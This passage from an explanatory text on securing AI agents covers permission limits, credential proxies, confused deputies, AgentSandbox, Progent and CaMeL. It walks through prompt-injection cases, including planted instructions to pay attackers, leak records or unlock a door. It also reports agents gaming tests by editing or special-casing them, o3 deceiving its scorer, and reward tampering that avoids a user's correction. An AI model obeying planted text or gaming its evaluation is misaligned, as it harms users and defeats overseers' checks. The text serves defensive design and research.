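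The gate also needs a goal that a program can recognise and an accurate description of every tool. "Email sent" is easy to define, but for the build fix, nobody can calculate the shortest route until the agent has read the log. The method is therefore most promising for routine office tasks, and it still needs testing on attacks written by other researchers.

### Blocked emergencies, lost solutions and workarounds

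Almost any limit can block an action that is needed in an emergency. An agent without permission to delete files cannot take down a customer list published by mistake. Designers can exempt actions that reduce harm, such as withdrawing a shared link, but even an apparently safe action can cause harm, as when a robot stops in a fire exit and blocks people's way out. Boeing gave MCAS more authority to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. A tighter limit would have made a sensor fault less dangerous but might have left the handling problem unsolved.

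Limits also rule out some good solutions, so an ideal agent never gains from them. Real agents can gain, as Anthropic's accuracy figures suggest, but a badly set restriction makes them fail. In Iyer and Babu's test, lowering the penalty λ to 0.5 reduced the share of completed tasks from 100% to 89%. The lower penalty looked more permissive, but it made the gate select the risky shortcut, which it was not authorised to take, so the gate blocked the task instead of taking the longer route.

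Agents can also get around a limit by combining permitted actions. An agent that cannot delete a file may be able to erase its contents. One that cannot send email may be able to write the text into a calendar event and invite an outsider, and the calendar service then delivers it. Even without an attacker, an agent trying to finish its task may look for another way when a tool call is denied.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk levels apply to single tools and don't cover such combinations. The people who assigned the levels also disagreed about some tools, including one that updates calendar events and could therefore move a legal deadline.

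Limiting the effect of an agent's actions is often more reliable than limiting a particular tool. An agent can avoid a $500 limit per payment by splitting a $2,000 invoice into four payments, but a cap on total daily spending would still apply. If a file service keeps old versions, staff can recover a file that the agent deleted or overwrote. Disclosure is harder to limit this way because nobody can add it up or undo it. For each tool the agent still has, the designer has to work out what information it could carry and who could receive it.

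## Limiting memory, credentials and other internal information

An agent's tools can only disclose information the agent has, so a designer can make the tools safer by limiting the information inside the system. The designer decides what each component can read and, separately, what it can change. Programmers have divided software in a similar way since the 1970s, originally to make it easier to modify.

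### Information hiding

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program into modules, the parts that different people write. The program takes lines of text and prints an alphabetical index in which each line appears once for every word in it, rotated so that that word comes first. For example, "The Old House" also appears as "Old House The" and "House The Old".

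The obvious design has separate modules for reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing the result. These modules all work directly on the lines in memory, so each one depends on how the memory is laid out. In Parnas's alternative, only a storage module depends on the layout. It holds the lines, and the other modules call its functions, for instance to get the third character of the second word in a line.

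If the programmers later change the layout, they have to rewrite every module in the step-by-step design but only the storage module in the alternative. Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module conceals a design decision that is likely to change, so the other modules can't depend on it. *Modularization by Information Hiding* gives an example of components that did depend on such a decision. Compiler and database specialists agreed on a data format over lunch and wrote it on a napkin, which they copied and filed. When the format later changed, nobody updated the napkin, and the components stopped working together.

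Information hiding also helps contain errors. If only the storage module can write to the lines, a garbled line must come from a fault in that module or from a bad request to it. In the step-by-step design, any module could have overwritten the line, so a programmer has to search all of them.

The principle applies to sharing too much information as well as sharing the wrong information. Parnas criticised his own rotation module because its interface guaranteed an order of results that the other modules did not need. This ruled out a version that produced the rotations already sorted. He also warned that frequent calls between modules could make his design much slower unless a tool inserted the called code directly. Compilers now often do this for ordinary software, but AI agents that have to ask each other for information are still slowed by the extra calls.

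Parnas's rule restricts what programmers know, and he noted that both designs could produce identical running code. The rule therefore provides no protection against a component that an attacker has taken over; the running system has to block that component's access. An earlier paper by Parnas, quoted in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), argued against relying on a programmer's restraint: "he should not possess information that he should not use". His argument applies even more to a coding agent, which can quickly read a large codebase and write code that relies on any detail it finds.

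### Who needs to read and who needs to write

Permission to read a piece of information and permission to change it carry different risks, and often different components need them. This table gives a sensible starting point for an agent:

| Information | Needs to read it | Needs to write it | Risk if others read it | Risk if others write it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The agent doing the task | The host program | Private details reach unrelated tasks | A false record of what the user asked for |
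| Long-term memory | Agents whose task requires the item | A component that checks new entries | Old secrets resurface | A planted instruction affects later sessions |
| Credentials | The program that makes the call | The administrator | Anyone with a copy can use the account | The agent works in an attacker's account |
| System instructions | The model | The developer | Attackers learn which rules to work around | The agent's job changes |
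| Other agents' messages | The agent that needs the result | The agent that did the work | One agent's private data spreads | An injected instruction spreads |
| Evaluation code, test answers and rewards | The evaluation program | The people who run the evaluation | The system aims at the test instead of the task | The system awards itself a high score |
| Logs | Auditors and maintenance staff | The host program, which can only add entries | The log leaks private data | The system hides what it did |
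| Settings | The host program | The administrator | Attackers find gaps | The agent removes its own limits |
| Model parameters | The program that runs the model | The training team | Outsiders can run and retrain a copy | The model's behaviour changes |

A model has to read its system instructions, in which the developer sets out its role and rules, so a user may get it to repeat them. Developers should therefore assume that these instructions will become public and keep passwords and customer data out of them. They also should not rely on the instructions alone to prevent harmful actions. This advice follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

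Agents that work together usually need each other's results but not each other's full histories. If a research agent reads 30 web pages and sends its whole context to a purchasing agent, an instruction planted on any of those pages reaches the agent that can spend money. A message with only a product number and a price carries much less risk, although the price may still be wrong.

Logs are useful for catching an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't edit them. The host program should therefore record each call itself instead of relying on the agent's account. An agent may still need to read recent error messages to fix a fault, but it rarely needs the entire log, which can contain other people's data.

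An agent that can edit its own settings effectively has every permission those settings control. *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Help Net Security's interview with KloudStax technology chief Vinay Thakker, includes a rule that the agent must not change its policy, configuration or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points). Thakker adds that some limits belong in separate systems, such as the firewall, so that they still hold if the agent gets around its own policy.

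### Memory and the AgentSandbox design

An assistant with long-term memory doesn't make the user repeat an address or a dietary preference. But if every task can read the whole memory, an attacker who takes over one task can read what the user disclosed in all the others.

An attack can do damage for longer if the agent has write access. In an exercise that Thakker recommends, a customer-support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions and leaks other customers' records in its replies, a few at a time, over the next week. Ending the session may not stop the leak, because if the attacker got the agent to save an instruction in its memory or in a reply template, the agent will read it in the next session. Staff then have to withdraw the agent's credentials and clean everything it could write to.

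Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose a design called AgentSandbox that separates the user's data from the agents that deal with outsiders. It works as follows:

1. The user gives a task to a persistent agent, which holds the user's profile and retrieves what might be relevant.
2. A data minimiser selects the part of this information that the task needs.
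3. A new, short-lived agent receives only that part and carries out the task.
4. A firewall checks every message between this agent and outside services against fixed rules and a fixed format.
5. A response filter checks the result before the persistent agent receives it.
6. The short-lived agent ends, and the persistent agent reports to the user.

In one example, the user wants a five-day trip to Paris. A compromised flight-search service returns an instruction to pay $500 to an attacker, and a compromised hotel service tries to obtain the user's social security number. The firewall should reject the instruction because it does not fit the format for flight results. The agent can't reveal the social security number because it never received it. If an attack succeeds, the damage should stay within one task.

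A separate component adjusts the policies of the data minimiser, the short-lived agent and the response filter based on how well earlier tasks went. It does not change the firewall's rules, so that a mistake in the learned policies does not remove the fixed checks. If the data minimiser rates a disclosure as too risky, it can withhold the information and have the agent ask the user for a justification.

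Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, a workplace messaging service. The attack was a prompt injection that asked the agent to do something harmful before the user's task. The agents ran on GPT-4o. These are averages over the four areas:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
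|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| Removing tools the task does not need | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Stopping when a detector finds an injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The paper's detailed results give an average attack rate of 44.35% for the undefended agent. The text gives 58.84%, but that is the agent's completion rate under attack. Compared with the 44.35% rate, AgentSandbox prevented about nine in ten successful attacks while reducing task completion by less than two percentage points, a much better balance than the detector achieved. However, the detector blocked every attack in banking and travel, where AgentSandbox let through 5.6% and 7.1% respectively.

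These results support AgentSandbox as a whole more strongly than they support separating memory. In one of the paper's cases, the user asks how much they spent in March 2022, and a bank transaction contains a planted instruction to send money. AgentSandbox blocked the transfer because its policy did not permit the payment tool for this task. Restricting tools without separating memory could also have blocked it.

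The data minimiser, the short-lived agent and the response filter also rely on prompts, so a suitable message might mislead them. Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It used a standard attack not adapted to the design, and models from 2024 and early 2025. The persistent agent remains a weak point because it still holds the entire profile and reads whatever passes the response filter.

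### Credentials and credential proxies

A model never needs to see a password to use the account behind it. With a credential proxy, the model writes a request without the secret, and a separate program adds the secret on the way to the service. Suppose the coding assistant wants to list the issues in repository A:

1. The assistant sends the request to the proxy.
2. The proxy verifies which agent is asking and whether that agent may make this request.
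3. The proxy obtains or looks up a credential for the call and attaches it.
4. GitHub returns the issues, and the proxy passes them on without the credential.

If the access token is kept out of the model's context and everywhere else the agent can read, a planted instruction to print it will fail. Thakker recommends also using credentials that expire quickly. Some services accept only a permanent key, and for these he considers a proxy the only way to keep the key out of the agent.

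Keeping the token in the proxy doesn't necessarily protect the account, because an attacker who controls the agent can delete the repository without seeing the token if the proxy will attach it to the delete request. Thakker warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy, and that it "concentrates" the agent's authority rather than removing it.

If ten agents each have a credential for a different service, an attacker who takes over one agent can reach one service. If a proxy instead holds all ten credentials and lets any agent use them, the number of agent-service pairs rises from 10 to 100, and the same attacker can reach all ten services. An attacker who takes over the proxy itself gets all ten credentials.

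Thakker describes several other mistakes. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the service's logs can't show which agent did what. If the proxy forwards the caller's own token from one service to the next, the token can be stolen from any of them. Moving secrets to a separate store may achieve little if they stay on the same machine as the agent. A proxy therefore needs its own least-privilege rules, with a separate identity for each agent and a list of allowed destinations.

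### Tests, scores and rewards

A system that can see how people will evaluate it may learn to satisfy the evaluation without doing the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in coding agents with *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions and told the agents to follow the descriptions, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating.

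GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks, drawn from real software projects, despite instructions to stop and report flawed tests. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

Zhong and colleagues then changed what the agents could access:

- With read and write access, the agents could cheat in all these ways.
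- With read-only access, the agents could no longer benefit from editing the tests, because the researchers restored the originals before scoring. They could still tailor their code to the tests.
- With the tests hidden, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, unaltered tasks.

Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks. This limited cheating well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but less well for models that used a wider range of methods. A practical compromise is to let the agent read some tests while it works and keep others hidden for the final evaluation.

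Besides permissions, the option to hand a flawed task to a person also affected how often the agents cheated. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may cheat at different rates.

Held-out test answers have to stay hidden from a model because its score is otherwise hard to interpret. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on its own but finds the answers to half of all the questions in its files. It scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. Anyone who sees only the score would overestimate the model, much as data leakage makes a prediction model look better than it is.

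In reinforcement learning, write access is an even greater problem because the reward determines what the system learns to do. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The agent might change the reward program or the feedback that trains it, or interfere with the program's information about the world. For example, a cleaning robot might cover the camera that detects dirt.

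Their example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The agent's reward is

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

where d and r should be 1 and −1. By mistake they start as −1 and 1, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the numbers between 1 and −1.

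With one diamond and two rocks available, the agent has these options:

| What the agent does | Reward it receives | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both numbers to 1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that plans perfectly for the highest reward chooses to tamper. Blocking the two squares is not enough, because the agent then earns more by avoiding the user than by accepting the correction. The designer therefore has to stop the agent both from writing to its reward and from preventing others from writing to it.

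Everitt and colleagues also examine ways to remove the incentive. One is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward numbers instead of those it expects to have later, so that it gains nothing by raising the later ones. But if the agent foresees that a correction would change its future behaviour, it still avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores this effect accepts the correction and collects the diamond. Guaranteeing that the incentive is gone requires further assumptions, including that the reward numbers affect only the agent's own choices.

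Everitt and colleagues thought that the agents of their time were mostly unable to tamper seriously. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had replaced a timing function to deceive the program scoring its work, according to a report from METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) that Zhong and colleagues cite. A training system should therefore calculate rewards in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and send back only the result.

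### Knowledge in the model's parameters

A developer can also limit the information stored in a model by removing material from its training data. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, the developer can't control what information such a model is given or who retrains it, and attackers can often undo its safety training with a few hundred steps of further training (fine-tuning).

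In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data holds up better. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without texts related to biological weapons. Their full filter searches each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". If a document contains at least two, a small language model trained on examples from experts determines whether to remove it. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training run.

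The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about that subject over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the original training run, so an attacker with more data and money might still succeed. The test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so the study does not directly measure whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

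Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also suppress the unwanted knowledge. While training on filtered data, they repeatedly adjust the model to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, which in their tests was medical research papers. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on such papers as one trained with filtering alone. The gain is large, but the model was small, and stronger suppression trades off against how well the model predicts the text it is supposed to know.

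Filters also remove harmless material. In the final phase of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the small language model reduced this to 4.96%, so almost half of the flagged documents passed the more careful check. A filtered model would also be a poor choice for a vaccine laboratory, which legitimately needs much of the missing knowledge.

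A model whose training data has been filtered can still read the missing information later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use this information if somebody put it in the context, for example through a search tool. Adding a training method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped against this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information. Developers can also restrict the search tool if they run the model as a service, but not if they release it for download.

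### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed applying such limits to very advanced AI. Drexler argued that people want particular tasks done, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and that none of these tasks requires every ability. Developers could therefore build many separate services, including services that develop new ones, rather than the single, self-improving agent pursuing goals in the world that many people expected.

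He gave three reasons why this should be easier to control:

- If information is missing from a system's inputs during training and use, the system can't use it or pass it on. This holds even if nobody understands how the system works internally or how it communicates with other components.
- If developers optimise a system for one task and penalise the use of computing resources, it will lose abilities that the task does not need, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers.
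- Developers can test and replace each service separately, and use independent services to check one another's work.

Drexler also noted that developers can limit the material a service learns from, compress what it has learned into a smaller model, or restore a saved copy after each task so that the service retains nothing from that task.

The argument about missing information has held up better than the one about unnecessary abilities. Developers now commonly use one general language model for translation, programming and travel bookings, so a translation service may also contain a good deal of knowledge about chemistry. Drexler accepted that broad knowledge can improve a translation, and thought a service could have it while its task remained narrow. The safety of such a service depends more on what it can do and what information it can retain. He also wrote that these controls would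 reduce but not eliminate the risks of general agents, and that combinations of safe components might behave unexpectedly.

One objection to dividing a system like this is that restricted components coordinate worse. Suppose one agent books a flight that lands at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, and another books a hotel from Tuesday afternoon because it can't see the flight. Sharing the arrival time would prevent this, but the designer has to anticipate the need. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to share something. A coordinating agent can check the overall plan, but it needs access to much of the information the designer wanted to keep separate.

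Components can also infer facts that the designer withheld. Drexler acknowledged that inference blurs the limits, though he pointed out that nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Many secrets are much closer to the available information. Suppose an agent can ask for a team's average salary but not for individual salaries. If ten people earn $60,000 on average, and the average is $62,000 after an eleventh person joins, the new employee earns

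11 × $62,000 − 10 × $60,000 = $82,000.

Each answer is harmless on its own, so the designer has to limit combinations of answers as well as individual items.

Restriction can also remove useful context. An agent that books a restaurant without knowing about the user's nut allergy may choose one that is dangerous for them. AgentSandbox lets agents ask for more information, but this helps only when they can tell that something is missing. The restaurant agent has no particular reason to ask about an allergy, so the component that holds the user's profile has to identify the allergy as relevant and send it.

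## Enforcing permissions outside the model

Limits on an agent's tools, memory and credentials hold only if something other than the model enforces them. An instruction such as "never delete files" leaves the delete tool and the agent's credential working, and text from an attacker can counteract the instruction.

Training a model to resist such text doesn't fully prevent attacks. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a smart-home agent protected by SecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injection. They combined the owner's request to read guests' messages with a guest's demand that the agent ignore that request and open the front door, and found that the attack remained practical.

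Telling agents how much privilege each tool carries helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that this cut larger models' premature use of over-privileged tools by half to two thirds. In most models, though, it mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. Privilege labels take little effort to add and are worth including, but the agent can still use the stronger tool.

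### Following one request through the check

Suppose an agent that pays invoices wants to pay $400 to a supplier called Acme. With an enforcement point in place, the request goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a structured call with the tool's name, the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. The host program sends the call to the enforcement point instead of the bank.
2. The enforcement point identifies the agent, the user it is working for and the task. It takes these from the host program's records and ignores anything the model has written about them.
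3. It checks whether this agent may make payments for this task.
4. It checks that Acme is on the list of approved suppliers.
5. It checks that the amount is within the limit and matches the invoice.
6. If every check succeeds, it adds the credential and forwards the call. Otherwise it refuses and returns the reason, so that the agent can correct a mistake or ask for help.
7. It records the requester, the call, the decision and the rule behind it.

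The record should include refusals, because a run of refused calls may be the first sign of a prompt injection. Every route from the agent to the bank also has to go through the check. If the agent can use a browser that is logged in to the same account, it can pay Acme, or anyone else, without being checked.

Surapani and colleagues divide the parties to a call into five layers: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the services that receive the calls. A service such as an email inbox also supplies text that may contain instructions. The enforcement point therefore has to combine a record of who passed authority to whom with a record of where the content that led to the call came from.

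*Secure agent tool usage*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends that the system check every tool call against a declared policy before running it, and pass along the identities of both the agent and the original user. This vendor guidance has no legal force, but a customer can test for compliance by looking for calls that reach a service without both identities.

Some rules need more information than a single call provides. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies into four classes, which look like this for the payment agent:

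| Class of rule | Example | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The call alone | No payment above $500 | The call |
| Earlier events | Pay only into an account that came from the supplier database | A record of earlier calls and results |
| Timing | A manager approved the payment within the past hour | The same record with times |
| Meaning | The message to the supplier must not be misleading | A judgement about free text |

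An ordinary program can apply the first three exactly. The fourth needs a person or another model, with all the uncertainty that brings.

### Access lists and capability tokens

An enforcement point needs a record of who may do what. This record is like a table with a row for each program, a column for each file, and the permitted operations in the cells. Access control lists store each column with its file, while capability systems store each row with its program, as a set of tokens.

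Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access lists and capability tokens behave differently in use, though the two seem to hold the same information and many computer scientists have treated them as equivalent. With an access list, a program names a file and the system then checks whether the program may open it, whereas with a capability token, the program can't refer to the file unless it holds the right to use it.

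Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* shows why this matters. About eleven years earlier, Hardy worked at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. One of its programs was a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

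The company's billing records were in a file in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user had no right to change that file.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse names in its own directory, but some users might have legitimate files there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The company added a way for the compiler to choose between its own permission and the user's, but other programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, some of which did not concern files.

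This happened because the compiler got a file's name from one source and the right to write to it from another. A token combines the two. The compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging file. The user cannot give it a token for the billing file because the user never had one. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, describes the same approach on a modern system. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited rights and passes the open file to the compiler, so an attempt to open the billing records would fail before the compiler started.

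| | Access control list | Capability token |
|---|---|---|
| Stored with | The resource | The program that uses it |
| Easy to look up | Who can reach this file | What this program can reach |
| Withdrawing access | Delete the entry | Switch off an intermediary or let the token expire |
| Typical failure | Confused deputy | Somebody copies a token sent over a network |

The intermediary in the third row is a small forwarding program. In Miller and colleagues' example, Alice gives Bob a token for the forwarder instead of the resource, and later tells the forwarder to stop. They point out that access lists work best with a stable set of users, because someone has to keep every list up to date. So in practice, each program a person starts tends to get all of that person's rights. This is a poor fit for language-model agents, which may create several sub-agents that each exist for a minute and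 need one file.

### Agents as confused deputies

A language-model agent is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If it runs the query with its own permission, the user gets the salaries. The enforcement point can prevent this by allowing a call only if both the user and the agent have the right to make it:

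allowed(call) = allowed(user, call) and allowed(agent, call).

One agent can also get another to misuse its permissions. In a test by Ji and colleagues, the user installed a third-party web search agent in a system that already had a door lock agent. Hidden instructions made the search agent ask all the other agents to unlock the front door whenever the user searched for something. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent did and carried out the request. The same happened when the request came from text planted in a search result.

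If the lock agent could open the door only with a token that came with the owner's request, the search agent would have no token to pass on. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes tokens of this kind, each tied to a purpose, for work that agents delegate to each other. It builds on macaroons, tokens that a holder can restrict before handing them over by attaching conditions such as "only this file" or "only today".

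Access tokens don't help when the agent legitimately holds both rights an attack needs, such as reading a private repository and writing to a public one. The enforcement point then has to forbid the combination, as Meta's Rule of Two does, or track where the text came from.

### Four layers of enforcement

Designers can place checks at several points between a model's output and its effect, for example when a coding assistant is fixing the build in repository A.

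An operating-system sandbox gives the assistant's commands their own files and processes, separate from the rest of the computer. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) mentions two common forms, containers and microVMs. Containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which makes escape harder but uses more memory. Neither restricts what the assistant does with files inside the sandbox or with credentials that work elsewhere.

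A network filter limits which destinations the sandbox can contact. It applies to every command, including scripts the assistant has just written. But most traffic is encrypted, so the filter can usually check the destination but not the content. It cannot distinguish a harmless comment on GitHub from one that contains a customer's address.

Service-side permissions are the checks that GitHub applies to the assistant's token. They work whichever program makes the call, even if an attacker has stolen the token and uses it from another computer. But GitHub has no information about the assistant's task, so a token that can write to repository A during a build fix can also write to it when the assistant was only asked for a summary.

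A tool-call policy fills that gap, because the host program has access to the task and the arguments of each call. But the policy covers only the calls that pass through it. If the assistant can use a general shell, one permitted shell call can perform many actions that the policy forbids as separate calls.

An attacker who takes over the assistant will find no personal files in the sandbox, can reach only GitHub and a package server through the filter, and cannot use the token to delete anything.

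| Attacker's aim | Sandbox | Network filter | GitHub's permissions | Tool-call policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a private key in the user's home folder | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops it unless the assistant has a shell |
| Send the code to the attacker's server | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Stops it unless the assistant has a shell |
| Delete repository A | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Stops it unless the assistant has a shell and the token |
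| Hide a back door in the proposed fix | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

No single layer reliably covers the first three rows. Nothing in the table stops the assistant from proposing a fix that contains a back door, because proposing code changes is its job, so somebody has to review the fix.

### Sensor and motor channels in ROS 2

Robots need similar checks between their own programs. Many robots run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a collection of software for building robots. Its programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. For example, a camera program publishes images to one topic, and the wheel driver reads speed commands from another. By default, any program that can join the robot's network can publish to the wheel topic.

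ROS 2 has optional security features that prevent this. The developer gives each program a certificate that proves its identity and a signed file that lists the topics it may read and the topics it may publish to. For a delivery robot, the policy might be:

| Program | May read | May publish |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Laser scans, map | Wheel speed |
| Camera display | Camera images | Nothing |
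| Wheel driver | Wheel speed | Wheel position |

When two programs connect, the communication software on each side checks the other's certificate and signed permissions file. If an attacker takes over the camera display and tries to publish a wheel speed, the software on the wheel driver's side rejects the connection. The attacker cannot widen the permissions by editing the file, because the signature would no longer match.

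The developer has to switch on ROS 2's security features and choose the strict setting. Under the permissive setting, a program without security files still starts and communicates unprotected. ROS 2 also applies permissions to a whole process, so if navigation and the camera display run in one process, each gets the other's access.

The policy restricts access to channels but not the contents of messages. The navigation program is allowed to publish wheel speeds, so it can publish a dangerous one, and the wheel driver or the motor has to enforce the speed limit. A program with direct access to the motor's cable can bypass the topics altogether, so the operating system's permissions have to restrict that access.

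### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool-call policy that works with many existing agents, and a version from May 2026 extends it considerably. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a numeric maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern.

In their main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. The email asks for a summary of the 20 most recent messages, which the agent should post to the user's own Slack account, "alice". By the time the agent is ready to post, its policy is:

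- allow search_emails when the sender and subject are those the user named
- allow get_slack_info
- allow read_emails when number = 20
- allow send_slack_msg when recipient = "alice"

One of the 20 messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the agent tries, Progent handles the call as follows:

1. It selects the rules for the tool the agent has called, which is send_email.
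2. It applies any "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules.
3. The first rule whose conditions match the arguments decides.
4. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

There is no rule for send_email, so the call fails. Progent can then end the run, ask the user or return an error. By default it returns an error with the reason and a reminder of the task. In the example, the agent then posts the summary.

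An ordinary program decides whether to allow each call, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. A language model writes the policy, but a separate check requires approval for any change that would expand permissions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark and on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. They approved every change to the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user.

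| Benchmark | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. On AgentDojo, a policy based only on the user's request and never updated still reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

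Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools before the agent starts. With that defence, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, because the defence doesn't restrict the arguments of tool calls. It can either withhold the Slack tool, which makes a task that needs Slack impossible, or grant it, which lets the agent write to anyone.

Progent also helped models that already had strong built-in defences. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%, and against a model trained with SecAlign from 4.8% to 0.3%. This supports using training and enforcement together, since each stops some attacks that the other misses.

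The AgentDojo test allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the results give little evidence on whether Progent can stop an agent from reading too much. Progent also does not check the agent's text output, so an injected instruction can still make the agent give the user a false answer. A user can install Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy cannot check tools built into the agent.

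Enforcing permissions outside the model works only if the policy is right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes writing policy rules by hand, and that planted text could lead the model that updates the rules to relax a restriction. The approval check in the May 2026 version addresses the second problem if the person approving changes pays attention.

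### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Progent's rule for Slack messages fixes the recipient but leaves the text open, so planted content can still end up in the summary. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), follows data through the whole task. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the system works like this:

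1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a set format, such as an email address.
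4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities, but they are labels on data and do not grant access as Hardy's tokens do.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a Slack channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3 p.m. The plan has three steps:

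messages = read_channel("general")
address = extract the email address of Bob from messages
send(address, "Meeting at 3pm")

The privileged model fixed the plan in advance, so an attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a fourth step or change the text of the message. The attacker can still redirect the message by posting a false address for Bob. But the address is tagged as coming from the channel, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the call.

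The tag for permitted readers protects secrets in a similar way. If only Alice and Bob may read a file, a policy can block its contents, or a summary of them, from being sent to Carol.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest given how much CaMeL restricts the agent, but a system built this way needs a new architecture, not just a wrapper around an existing agent.

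The separation protects the plan better than the data. Ji and colleagues tested a case in which the owner of a smart home asked CaMeL to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A policy that rejects IDs taken from messages would have prevented this, but also blocked the owner's request. The only safe way to do the task is probably to show the ID to the owner, who may not recognise it.

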